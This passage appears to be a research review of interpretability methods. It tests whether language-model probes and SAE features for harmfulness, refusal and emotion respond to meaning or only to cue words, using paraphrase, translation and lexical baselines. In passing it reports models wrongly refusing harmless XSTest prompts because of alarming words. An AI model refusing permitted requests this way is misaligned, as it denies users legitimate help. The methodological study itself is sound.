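Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by using GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts are benign, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share it classified as benign.

The probes classified between 8% and 37% of the harmless prompts correctly, so they still classified at least 63% as harmful. GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts to change their sentence patterns while keeping the new, harmless meaning. The table gives the results for probes whose ordinary training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

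| Model | Source of harmful prompts | Accuracy on original prompts | Cleaned prompts called benign | Cleaned and reworded prompts called benign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
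| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

These results suggest that the probes responded more to sentence templates, such as "How to make a …", than to words for harmful things. If they had mainly detected harmful vocabulary, removing it should have led them to classify most of the prompts as benign, but their classifications barely changed until GPT-4o altered the sentence patterns. In the funeral example, a similar feature would respond to the usual opening of a funeral notice and stay active when a notice with that opening announced a village fair.

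The cleaning method complicates this. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, so parts of the harmful vocabulary may have survived as shared letters or tokens. One example in its instructions changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". The probes may also have reacted to the oddness of such phrases, since the ordinary training prompts contained nothing similarly odd. The later rewording probably made the text more natural as well as changing the template.

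Wang and colleagues also did not report how the probes treat harmful requests reworded in the same way. If the probes depended on templates alone, they should miss most of these requests. The poor results on unfamiliar collections suggest that they would, but those collections differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in template. A crossed design, which varies content and wording independently, would separate these effects.

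The evidence about words comes from XSTest, a collection of prompts that includes harmless requests containing alarming words, for example a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes classified 40% to 80% of these requests as harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes also rely on trigger words.

That may be true, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the words. Many XSTest prompts are how-to questions, which resemble the templates of the harmful training prompts. The probes had error rates of 63% to 92% on the cleaned prompts, which were meant to contain no alarming words, so a familiar template could account for the XSTest errors even if "kill" had no effect. The test lacks a control that uses the same questions with the alarming word replaced, such as how to start a Python process. If the probes flagged those questions much less often, the words would be responsible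 for the difference.

Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But these prompts came from the original collections, where word counts also distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones well. Asking about the cleaned prompts would have been more informative.

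### A harmfulness direction that passed

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also used prompts from XSTest and came to a more favourable conclusion. It tested whether three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent that a request is harmful separately from their decision to refuse it.

At each layer, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored any new prompt by comparing its activation h with these two averages:

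s = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

A positive score means the prompt is closer to the harmful requests. The model refused some harmless XSTest prompts, evidently because of their wording. These prompts are a useful test because a representation of alarming words should give them positive scores.

At the last token of the user's request, the wrongly refused prompts were on average closer to the harmless requests at most layers in all three models. Harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted were closer to the other harmful ones. At the end of the input, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, prompts instead grouped by whether the model refused them.

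Zhao and colleagues also changed the model's activations while asking it whether a user's request could cause harm. When they shifted the activations of a harmless request in the harmfulness direction, the model tended to answer that it could. When they shifted them in the refusal direction, the model still tended to answer "No". So the harmfulness direction influences the model's judgement of harm and does more than trigger a refusal.

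This is better evidence for a representation of meaning than passing a test on ordinary paraphrases, because the test used prompts in which alarming words and harmful intent do not occur together. But it does not rule out every kind of word detector. One of Zhao and colleagues' prompts is a question about how to kill the lights in a room. "Kill" is alarming, but "lights" and "room" are typical of harmless requests, so a detector that adds up evidence from all the words could also classify the prompt as harmless. The steering results do not rule this out, because they show how the direction affects the answer, not which words in a request activate it.

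The finding can be partly reconciled with the high error rates that Wang and colleagues report on XSTest, although the two seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues report averages, and the average prompt can be on the harmless side even if 40% of prompts are not, though this would be much less likely with an error rate of 80%. The methods also differ. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate two collections as well as possible, which favors using any difference in templates. Zhao and colleagues took the average of each group and drew their harmful requests from three collections, so the quirks of any one collection may have mattered less.

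### Features that survive translation

Translation removes more of the surface form than any paraphrase within a language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, which differ in alphabet as well as wording, and compared the SAE features active in Gemma-3-27B at the last token of each sentence.

Karne measured the overlap between two sets of active features as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, the overlap averaged 0.39 over all layers and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The average was 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one, and 0.63 for an English sentence and its English paraphrase.

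The SAEs had roughly 10 to 20 active features at a time. With 15 in each set, these averages correspond to about 12 shared features for an English paraphrase, 8 for a Russian one and 3 or 4 for an unrelated sentence. So about half the features were still active in the Russian paraphrase, which had none of the English words, and most of that overlap came from the shared content.

Karne reads this as evidence of abstract meaning, and it rules out dependence on English spelling or tokens. But a translation can also act as a neighbour swap. Multilingual models give equivalent sentences similar representations in their middle layers, so "funeral" and its Russian equivalent may well share a direction, just as "funeral" and "burial" do. A distributed word detector that covers both languages would still respond after translation. Ruling it out would require Russian text that also avoids Russian funeral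 words, much as some tests of emotion features avoid the emotion's name.

Features that stay active on a paraphrase in one language can also fail on a paraphrase in another. Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described content. These features still missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in a reworded English sentence. The selection exaggerates this difference because it favoured features that work in English and Russian.

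Comparing the two Serbian alphabets avoids that problem. Serbian speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and converting a text from one to the other doesn't change its words or meaning. The features missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one.

Karne attributes the misses to how much text of each kind was in the model's training data. If so, the model may have interpreted the Serbian sentences less accurately, and the misses are not evidence that the features detect words. Researchers could check the model's comprehension by asking it in Serbian what each sentence is about.

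## Which rewordings remove the cue vocabulary?

A rewording can change nearly every letter of a text and still give a word detector many cues. The table shows nine kinds of rewording of the sentence "The mourners left the funeral before noon", ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Rewording | Example | What it removes | What it leaves | Risk to meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word order and inflection | Before noon, every mourner had left the funeral. | The exact sequence of words | All the cue words | Very low |
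| Synonym swap | The bereaved left the burial before noon. | The original cue words | Their close neighbours | Moderate: wrong senses, opposites |
| Free rewriting by a language model | By midday, everyone who had come to pay their respects had gone home from the funeral. | Most of the phrasing and some cue words | Other cue words, synonyms, set phrases | Low |
| Translation | Die Trauergäste verließen die Beerdigung vor Mittag. | All the English words | The cue words of the other language | Low, if the model reads the language well |
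| Cue words absent from training | The pallbearers left the crematorium before noon. | Every cue word the probe was trained on | Similar words | Low |
| Words also far from every training cue | The organist left before noon, and his sister took the lilies home. | Close neighbours too | Weak associations | High: this could be a wedding |
| Definition or roundabout description | They left before noon, after the ceremony for saying goodbye to someone who has died. | Names for the occasion | Cue words in the definition | Moderate: reads oddly |
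| Scene under a list of banned words | His sister read out his favourite poem, each of them threw in a handful of earth, and by noon they had gone. | Every word on the list | Typical words that nobody listed | High: readers or the model may miss the occasion |
| Invented name, defined earlier | They left the dorrel before noon. | All cue words near the point of measurement | The words of the definition | High: the model must learn a word from one definition |

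### Small edits and synonyms

Using many kinds of paraphrase does not by itself make a test stronger. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses an existing typology of 25 kinds, which include related word forms, synonym substitution, and replacing one word with a phrase. The typology sorts paraphrases by linguistic operation, so changing "funeral" to "burial" and changing it to "send-off" both count as synonym substitution, although the second probably moves the representation much further. A researcher could therefore use every kind on the list and still only replace words with others that have similar representations.

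Whether synonym substitution removes the cue vocabulary depends largely on where the synonyms come from. A thesaurus groups words by meaning, so it sometimes offers a rare word such as "obsequies", whose representation may be some distance from that of "funeral". Choosing replacements by embedding distance instead selects words close to "funeral", which are the ones a distributed word detector handles best. It can also select "wedding", which changes the occasion.

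Even a correct synonym can make a paraphrase unrealistic. In an example from *Say It Another Way* (2025), the paraphraser changed "stayed behind" to "lingered behind" and "calm" to "pacify". One annotator accepted the result, but another rejected it as unrealistic. Annotators judged between 33% and 92% of the paraphrases valid, depending on the kind of rewording and the model that wrote it.

### How much a language model's paraphrase keeps

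Researchers who ask a language model to reword a text usually let it choose the words. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human-written documents while keeping the meaning, and compared the vocabularies of the two versions. Their overlap score, normally the share of the smaller vocabulary that also occurs in the larger, ranged from 0.49 for answers on informal forums to 0.77 for encyclopedia-style text. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its word choices more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the overlap by at most 0.05.

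These figures are high enough to weaken a paraphrase test even against a detector of one particular word. If a rewriter keeps each word independently with a probability between 0.49 and 0.77, a text with four cue words retains at least one of them unchanged 93% to 99.7% of the time. The overlap scores may include words like "the", which nearly always survive, so the rate for cue words could be lower, but a rewriter is especially likely to keep "funeral".

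When the rewriter does change a word, it tends to choose one with a similar meaning. In one group of synonyms that Huang and colleagues examined, human writers mostly used "important", while the model used a mix of words such as "crucial" and "significant".

Low overlap in phrasing does not guarantee that the cue vocabulary is gone either. *IdeaLens* (2026) studied whether a person or a model came up with the ideas in a document. To hide the original wording, it summarised each document as an outline and had the outline paraphrased. Only 0.8% of the five-word sequences in the paraphrased outlines also occurred in the documents. But in the worked example, about government bonds, "buybacks" became "repurchases", "unemployment" became "joblessness" and "defense spending" became "military expenditures". A detector of financial vocabulary would respond almost identically to both versions. Changing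 one word in five is enough to break a five-word sequence, so the measure is nearly useless for detecting cue words, though it is useful for detecting copied text.

Human paraphrasers would not necessarily remove more of the cue vocabulary than language models do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and language models revised the same essays, and the models replaced far more of the vocabulary. But people revising their own essays have little reason to avoid their earlier words, so a person told to avoid them might replace many more.

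The usual quality checks can make the problem worse. In a study comparing SAE features across languages, Karne kept a paraphrase only if a sentence-embedding model gave it a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the original. Native speakers then accepted 96% of the English paraphrases without corrections. The filter helps protect against changes of meaning, but embedding similarity also reflects shared vocabulary, so such a filter tends to keep neighbour swaps and could reject texts that describe a funeral without funeral words.

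### Translation as another neighbour swap

Translation can act as a neighbour swap, as noted earlier, if a word and its translation have similar representations inside the model.

There is causal evidence that a language model can represent the meaning of a single word in a form shared across languages. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) studied how a small multilingual model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translates nouns. In the paper's illustration, the model is about to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace its activations at that word with an average of the activations for "mill", taken from translations between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. The model then writes "moulin", French for "mill". Across 256 pairs of concepts, the intervention produced the intended word about as reliably as ordinary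 translation, or more reliably, for most language pairs.

The average could not have worked if each language had its own unrelated representation of "mill". The prompts were also just lists of word pairs and described no situation. So the model represents individual words in a way that several languages share, which is enough for a word detector to keep working after translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports a similar result for particular attention heads. Transferring the output of these heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one changed which concept the model wrote, but it still wrote in Chinese.

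Translations and paraphrases of whole sentences seem to preserve much the same thing. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* averaged the representations of a sentence's translations into six languages, then removed that direction from the representations of the English sentence and its English paraphrase, which made the two much less similar. So a large part of what the paraphrase shares with the original is also in the translations. A feature that responds to this shared part will pass both the paraphrase and translation tests, so passing the second adds little to passing the first.

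The similarity doesn't even require a model that has seen both languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that were each trained on a single language, using a score that is 1 when two models arrange the same sentences in the same way. The score averaged 0.78 for translated sentences, against 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled so that they no longer matched. We would expect this if representations come from word co-occurrence, since the words for "funeral", "coffin" and "priest" appear together in most languages.

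Distant languages matched less well in that comparison, with scores of 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. A tester might therefore prefer a distant language, but the model may not read it well. Körner and colleagues found that a language's alignment with the shared representation depends on its share of the training data. Their model could hardly translate Welsh or Swahili, which were not in its training data, so a failure in either language would be weak evidence of word-cue detection.

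Translation still removes somewhat more than a paraphrase does. In Karne's data, the overlap between active features was 0.50 for a Serbian sentence and its Russian translation in the same alphabet, compared with 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase. That is about 10 shared features instead of 12.

### New words, near and far

A stricter approach is to test a probe only on cue words that did not occur in its training texts. As the hypernym classifiers showed, the closer the new words are to the old ones, the less strict this test is.

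The simple model of word representations shows how much distance is needed. Suppose again that the probe's direction is the average of the vectors for n training words, any two of which have cosine similarity c. If a new word has similarity s to each of them, the probe keeps this fraction of its value:

s / (c + (1 − c)/n)

With ten training words and c = 0.6, a new word at s = 0.6 keeps 94% of the value, as before. A word at s = 0.3 keeps 47%, and one at s = 0.1 keeps only 16%. A researcher who counts anything above half as active would classify the probe as inactive on the last two words.

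That holds for one word at a time, but if attention adds up the contributions of a whole passage at its last token, five words at s = 0.1 together supply 78% of what one training word would. A text made of distant words is a good test only if it contains few of them or if their contributions don't accumulate. The similarities also have to be measured at the layer the probe reads.

SAE features pose a further complication because an SAE learns from a large, general body of text that contains practically every word. The nearest equivalent to using words absent from that text is to list the tokens on which the feature is most active and choose words that are far from all of them.

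A word that brings a funeral to mind on its own has usually occurred in many texts about funerals, so its representation tends to be near those of other funeral words. Words with more distant representations, such as "organist" and "lilies", are also associated with other occasions, so they can convey a funeral only in combination, as they do in a description of a scene.

### Definitions

A definition replaces the name of the occasion with several other words, but these are often cue words themselves. It normally gives a broader category and what distinguishes this case from others in it. For a funeral, the category is a ceremony and the distinguishing part is that someone has died. Without "died", the definition would also fit a retirement party, but that word is one of the detector's strongest cues.

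A roundabout description can avoid the word "funeral", for example "the party at which the guest of honour hears none of the speeches", and few of the words in it are typical of funerals. But the joke changes the register, and a feature for occasions that call for a solemn style could reasonably be inactive on a flippant sentence. Such rewordings are safer for testing a feature that tracks the topic of funerals than for testing one that tracks the expected tone.

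### AIPsy-Affect, a set of scenes without emotion words

The most systematic attempt to write scenes without using a list of banned words is *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), a set of 480 short English texts for testing whether a model's representations of emotion depend on emotion words. Its core is 192 vignettes about people in emotional situations, with four for each combination of eight emotions (rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance) and six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. Since every emotion occurs in every kind of situation, a researcher can distinguish a feature for rage from one for financial betrayal.

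A vignette may not contain the name of its emotion, a close synonym, a related word form or a phrase with the same meaning. For rage, this rule excludes "furious", "livid", "fury" and "lost his temper". Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote all the vignettes under this rule. They were then compared with lists of emotion words and run through VADER, a program that scores a text's sentiment from values assigned to individual words. Keeman rewrote the texts that either check flagged.

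Each vignette has a neutral version with the same characters, objects and setting, similar sentence structure and about the same length. In one rage vignette, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund through small withdrawals, and he keeps reaching for the phone without making a call. In the neutral version, the fund has grown through automatic deposits, and the father picks up the phone to look at the account. The two texts are 82 and 81 words long.

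The other 96 texts are 48 milder vignettes and 48 vivid descriptions of scenes where nothing is at stake for anyone, such as a lathe cutting brass. The vivid descriptions test whether a probe responds to rich detail rather than emotion.

Keeman checked the set with three existing tools:

- **VADER** rated the emotional vignettes as significantly more negative than their neutral versions. None of the strongly positive or negative words it found was the name of an emotion.
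- **The NRC Emotion Lexicon**, which links about 14,000 English words to emotions, found slightly fewer emotion-related words in the emotional vignettes (6.0% of words) than in the neutral versions (7.1%). It could not tell the eight emotions apart.
- **A contextual classifier**, a small language model fine-tuned to assign one of seven emotion labels, gave the emotional vignettes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, against 0.24 for the neutral ones. But it chose the right category for only 5.2% of them. On 90 comparison texts from a public collection, which do contain emotion words, it was right 82.5% of the time.

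Guessing among seven labels would be right about 14% of the time. The classifier did worse because it put most of its probability on disgust, almost regardless of the intended emotion. Keeman concludes that the emotion in these texts is in the situation, not the vocabulary, and that methods that depend on emotion keywords can't recover it.

The fall from 82.5% to 5.2% is good evidence that the ban on emotion words worked. This classifier evidently relied on those words to identify emotions, and the vignettes no longer contain them. Part of the fall may have other causes, such as the imperfect match between the eight emotions and the seven labels. Keeman also lists as a limitation that no independent group of readers has confirmed that each vignette evokes the intended emotion.

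### Situational vocabulary

A ban on the names of emotions still allows situational vocabulary, which names no emotion but is typical of situations that cause one. The keyword-free vignettes contain the words "death", "died", "withdrawal" and "violations", which are the reason VADER could distinguish the two sets.

Keeman regards this as harmless because the words are part of the story and VADER's scores often have the opposite sign from the intended emotion. The typical score was negative for amazement and admiration but slightly positive for rage and grief. Leaked emotion words should have produced the reverse pattern.

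This argument works for the question of which emotion a text conveys, but not for the simpler question of whether a text is emotional at all, because a detector can use "died" as a sign of strong emotion without identifying which emotion it is.

The effect is also larger than the conclusion suggests. The test statistics in *AIPsy-Affect* imply that VADER rates a random emotional vignette as more negative than a random neutral text 69% of the time. The contextual classifier rates the emotional text as more emotional 73% of the time. A general word list, not adapted to these texts, therefore separated the two sets almost as well as a language model that reads words in context. A probe has a big advantage over VADER because it can be fitted to whichever direction in the activations best separates these sets. Keeman does not report a word-based classifier trained on the vignettes, so it is unknown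 how well the vocabulary alone would separate them from the neutral texts.

Matching texts more closely can't fully remove word cues, because any difference in meaning has to come from some difference in wording. Two texts that share their characters, setting and structure will differ only in the words that convey what is at stake, such as "withdrawal" in one and "deposits" in the other. The important question is whether individual words are enough to reveal the answer or only combinations of words are.

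### The earlier battery and its perfect scores

*AIPsy-Affect* contains no experiments on a model's activations. For a demonstration, it refers to a smaller, earlier set of 96 vignettes and 96 neutral texts. Keeman (2026) used that set in *Whether, Not Which* to test six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

Linear probes distinguished emotional from neutral texts with an AUC of 0.999 or 1.000 in every model. They reached that level at layer 3 of 32 in one Llama model and within the first 38% of layers in every model. Probes that identified one of the eight emotions reached 0.93 to 0.99, slightly below their almost perfect scores on texts with emotion words. The drop was smaller in the larger models.

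Keeman concludes that one mechanism detects that something emotionally important is happening, without depending on keywords, and a second identifies the emotion and benefits from keywords. On this reading, the results have "falsified" the hypothesis that emotion circuits merely detect keywords.

Passages that name no emotion rule out a detector that responds only to the names of emotions. The probes could still be adding up words that describe the situation. The paper's opening example is a grief vignette with a table set for two, an untouched plate, a photo and a small urn. It contains no emotion words, but "urn" is a strong cue to a death.

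The early-layer result fits word-cue detection at least as well. Individual words are easiest to identify in the early layers, and a few attention steps are enough to gather what those words have in common at the last token. Working out what an untouched plate implies would presumably take more layers. Keeman's explanation, that detecting importance finishes sooner because it is a simpler computation than naming an emotion, is also plausible, but adding up charged words is even simpler.

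Keeman considered a different objection, that the probes might detect vivid storytelling, because the neutral texts were, by the paper's own description, comparatively flat and procedural. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid texts without emotional content, about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, and applied the finished probe from the smallest instruction-tuned model. It classified none of them as emotional, and their average score was 0.04, against 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. This convincingly answers the objection about vividness, but it doesn't show whether the probe relies on situational vocabulary. Texts about watchmaking contain no urns or deaths, so a word detector would not classify them as emotional either.

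One detail of this control suggests that the probe responds to words. At the layer labelled 0, the vivid texts scored 0.32 on average, and some scored above 0.5. Keeman explains that the probe is "effectively a bag-of-words classifier" at that depth and that the vivid texts shared some vocabulary with the emotional ones. The false alarms had gone by layer 10, which Keeman takes as a sign that the model had by then computed the emotional meaning. It could equally mean that later layers separate charged words more clearly from descriptive ones.

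Other results in the study support a role for context, at least in identifying the emotion. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, disabling any one of 12 attention layers removed more than 20% of the accuracy on keyword-free texts, while only one layer had that large an effect when emotion words were present. It is not obvious why a model that only looked up situational words would need so many more layers. But the contrast almost vanished in the larger models, where hardly any single attention layer was critical for either kind of text.

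Probes trained on texts with emotion words also worked on the keyword-free vignettes, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.94 for the eight emotions. The probes therefore could not have been detecting only emotion names, but they might have been detecting situational words, because people who write about their grief also mention deaths and hospitals.

The cross-topic comparison could have provided more evidence. Grief vignettes in the earlier battery cover bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship, which have little vocabulary in common. If their activations were more similar to each other than to those of vignettes about other emotions, situational words would be a poor explanation. Keeman ran 48 such tests, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with four vignettes per topic, the tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size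 observed, so the results are not evidence for or against word-cue detection. The larger battery, which has twice as many topics, should make this comparison more informative.

Training the emotional-or-neutral probes on two topics and testing them on the third would also remove much of the vocabulary shared between training and test texts. For the emotion categories, Keeman trained on a random four-fifths of the texts and tested on the rest. If the emotional-or-neutral probes used the same split, a test vignette about bereavement usually had others about bereavement in the training set, and could share words like "urn" with them.

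### When a scene is free of cues

For the funeral feature, a list of banned words has to go well beyond "funeral" and its synonyms. It should include "coffin", "hearse", "wreath" and "condolences", and probably "hymn" and "black tie". A cue can still easily get past such a list, as in the scene in the table where each person throws in a handful of earth. "Earth" is an ordinary word, but "a handful of earth" is a stock detail of burials.

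The list can't grow forever, since a text without any informative words would not describe a funeral. But there is a reasonable place to stop. For each word w in a text, consider how much more common it is in texts about funerals than in other texts:

p(w | funeral) / p(w | other)

A detector that weighs the words separately in effect multiplies these ratios. The word "coffin" might contribute a factor of 200 (all numbers here are illustrative). In the earlier sentence about six people who carried her father up the hill, the factors might be 1.5 for "carried", 2 for "father" and 1.2 for "hill", which multiply to only 3.6. Most readers will still think of a funeral, because people rarely carry someone's father up a hill for any other reason. A scene counts as free of cues here if the product stays close to 1 and readers still recognise the occasion.

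Such a scene is hard to write, and the risk that readers or the model will miss the occasion is at its highest here.

### Invented names

An invented name lets the researcher measure the feature at some distance from the cues. Suppose a story explains that islanders hold a "dorrel" a few days after a boat comes back empty, and that everyone walks behind the family. Several sentences later, the story says "They left the dorrel before noon", and the researcher measures the feature at "dorrel" in that sentence.

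The model has presumably never seen the word, so its representation can't have picked up associations with coffins and hymns during training. No other word in the sentence suggests a funeral. If the feature is active there, the information must have come from the explanation.

That is not decisive, because attention can carry forward cue words as well as an understanding of the occasion. If the explanation had said that a dorrel is held when someone has died, a detector of death-related words could be active at "dorrel" simply because "died" appeared nearby. So the explanation must itself describe a scene without cue words, which is as hard to write here as in any other test. The method also assumes that the model can learn a new word from a single explanation, which the researcher can check by asking it what happens at a dorrel.

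## How can one check that the vocabulary is gone?

A reworded text is free of cue vocabulary if no method can identify it as describing a funeral from its individual words alone. A researcher can test this directly, preferably before running the feature on the rewordings, because it is tempting to find fault with a text only after the feature has failed on it.

### List the cues from the feature itself

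The feature is a better guide to funeral words than intuition, which will produce "coffin" but may miss "lilies" or "late" (as in "her late father"). The researcher runs the feature over a large body of ordinary text, averages its value for each token, and lists the tokens with the highest averages. Ma and colleagues also started from a feature's strongest tokens when they chose what to insert into ordinary passages.

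The strongest token is not always the cue, though. A full stop was almost always among the strongest tokens for Zhang and colleagues' conscientiousness feature. For such a feature, the researcher can delete the words of a text one at a time and see which deletions lower the feature's value most.

The list of words to remove also has to come from the feature under test. *Beyond Token Scale* compares ordinary SAEs, which take one token's activation as input, with SAEs that take the average activation of a whole passage. For each SAE, it selects one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking (revising a plan after an obstacle). A language model then rewrites 100 passages of each kind, leaving out the usual cue words, the tokens on which the ordinary SAEs' features were most active, and direct equivalents. One type of passage-level SAE still detected 66% of the rewritten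 backtracking passages, while the ordinary SAEs detected under 5%.

As precautions, the study set each feature's threshold in advance so that at most 5% of background texts exceeded it, and a blind review removed failed rewrites before any scoring. But the listed tokens came from the ordinary SAEs. A passage-level feature has no single strongest token, because it is computed from an average. The 66% result shows that this feature can activate without the ordinary SAEs' cue words, but it may still depend on other words that the rewrites kept.

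### Add neighbours at the feature's own layer

The list should also include words that the feature would respond to but that were rare in the text it ran on. These words should be chosen from neighbours in the layer that the feature takes as input, because older word vectors are a poor guide to those neighbours and Rizwan and colleagues found that the influence of word identity does not decrease steadily with depth.

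One way to find words that the model represents similarly to the cues is to put each word of a large vocabulary, say 20,000 words, into the same neutral sentence and record the activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses "This is a …" and combines the activations when a word has several tokens. The researcher then subtracts the average activation of all the words and adds those with the highest cosine similarity to each cue to the cue list.

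The same run allows a more direct check, because it gives the feature's value on each of the 20,000 words. Any word that activates the feature in a neutral sentence belongs on the list, even if its overall representation is not close to that of "funeral".

### Measure what survived

The first measurement is exact overlap, the number of listed words that still occur in the rewording. The count should include other forms of the same word, such as "buried" for "bury", and set phrases such as "passed away".

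The second is how close each remaining word x comes to its nearest cue:

s(x) = the highest value of cos(h_x, h_c) over all cues c

The highest s in a text matters more than the average, since one close neighbour is enough to trigger detection under maximum pooling. The number of moderately close words matters too, because weak associations can add up.

With several hundred cues on the list, almost any word will be fairly close to one of them. The researcher therefore needs to take the same measurement on texts of equal length about other occasions. Suppose the highest similarity between a word and a cue in those texts is typically 0.35. A reworded funeral text that scores 0.37 is then about as free of funeral vocabulary as they are, while one that scores 0.60 probably contains a closely related word that was swapped in for a cue.

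Even a careful list of cue words can miss most of the signal. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) classified Reddit comments by emotion using only averages of static embeddings (fixed word vectors such as GloVe's). The AUC over 27 emotions was 0.79 to 0.82, depending on the set of vectors. Removing every comment that contained any of 244 emotion words, including synonyms and related forms, eliminated about a quarter of the comments but lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

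### Train classifiers that see only words

A lexical baseline can pick up cues that nobody listed. The researcher trains it to separate the original funeral texts from texts about other things, then runs it on the rewordings without further training. The texts about other things must go through the same kind of rewording, or the classifier may respond to the paraphraser's style. Three baselines are worth running:

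| Baseline | What it sees | What happens when "burial" replaces "funeral" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | How often each word occurs | It loses the cue, unless "burial" was also in the training texts |
| Averaged static embeddings | One fixed vector per word, averaged over the text | It keeps much of the cue |
| Probe on input embeddings | The model's own token embeddings, averaged before the first layer | It keeps much of the cue if the model's embeddings for the two words are similar |

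Word counts miss the swap because a word-count classifier learns a separate weight for each word, and a word that never occurred in training has no weight. A linear classifier on averaged embeddings computes

score = w · (1/n) Σ e_i + b = (1/n) Σ (w · e_i) + b

where e_i is the vector of the i-th word and n is the number of words. Each word again contributes its own weight, w · e_i, but all these weights come from the same vector w. If the vectors for "funeral" and "burial" are similar, their weights usually will be too, even if "burial" never occurred in training. The baseline is in effect a distributed word detector that the researcher has built on purpose. If it still works on the rewordings, a word detector inside the language model could work on them as well.

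Barenholtz describes a case where the choice of baseline changed the conclusion. An earlier study had found a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences about pain ("The knife slices into my finger") from matched controls, with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. Independent reviewers tried to separate the sentences with keywords, reached at most 0.73, and concluded that the separation was not lexical. Averaged static embeddings reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences. The weakest of the 25 models beat the best keyword score by 0.18 but the best embedding score by only 0.03.

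Barenholtz also tested a ban on naming emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had told a language model to write stories about an emotion without using the emotion's name or its synonyms. Their stories are not public, so Barenholtz used stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt. A classifier using averaged embeddings separated each emotion from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. A version that learned from no stories and used only the static vectors of the emotions' names still reached 0.75 to 0.80, so the stories contained many words close to the banned ones.

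### Probe the input embeddings

The third baseline uses the language model's own input embeddings, before any layer has combined information from different words. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes to distinguish positive from negative sentiment in Gemma 3 1B, using different adjectives for training and testing. The probe on the input embeddings was 100% accurate, because the test adjectives had embeddings close to those of the training adjectives. High accuracy at later layers is therefore not evidence of what the model computes.

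Leung then changed the label so that no single word could predict it. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative, and each adjective was equally common in both classes. The probe on the input embeddings now performed at chance (50%), because the model had to combine the two words before the label could be decoded. Probe accuracy rose to 100% by layer 8.

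The check needs to use the average of the input embeddings over the whole text, at least when the cues could be anywhere in it. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes for the concept of ambition on Llama-3-8B. The probe was 87% accurate on the average of the input embeddings. Probes that read only the final token's input embedding were close to 50%, since one token, often a full stop, carries almost no information about the rest of the text. A researcher who ran only the final-token probes would wrongly conclude that the text contains no word cues.

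### Hold the feature to the strongest baseline

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline. It defines the probe's contribution as its best accuracy at any layer minus that baseline's accuracy. The rule is sound, but taking the best of many layers favours the probe, so the researcher should choose the layer on separate data.

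Activations can add little to what word counts already predict, even when a probe is fairly accurate. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) classified texts into ten emotions, where guessing gives 10%. Its best probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for word counts and 54.5% for a probe on the input embeddings. Words alone therefore account for 83% of the best probe's accuracy above chance. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), word counts predicted the strength of the evidence for a medical claim better than the activations of any of the 22 models did, and adding the activations to the word counts made the predictions worse.

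How well word counts predict a label also depends on which label it is. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for word counts on toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). On sentiment, word counts reached only 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that used activations. The word-count baseline needs enough training texts. On toxicity, its AUC was 0.90 with about 5,000 labelled texts but 0.84 with 500, so training it on a small sample makes the feature look better than it is.

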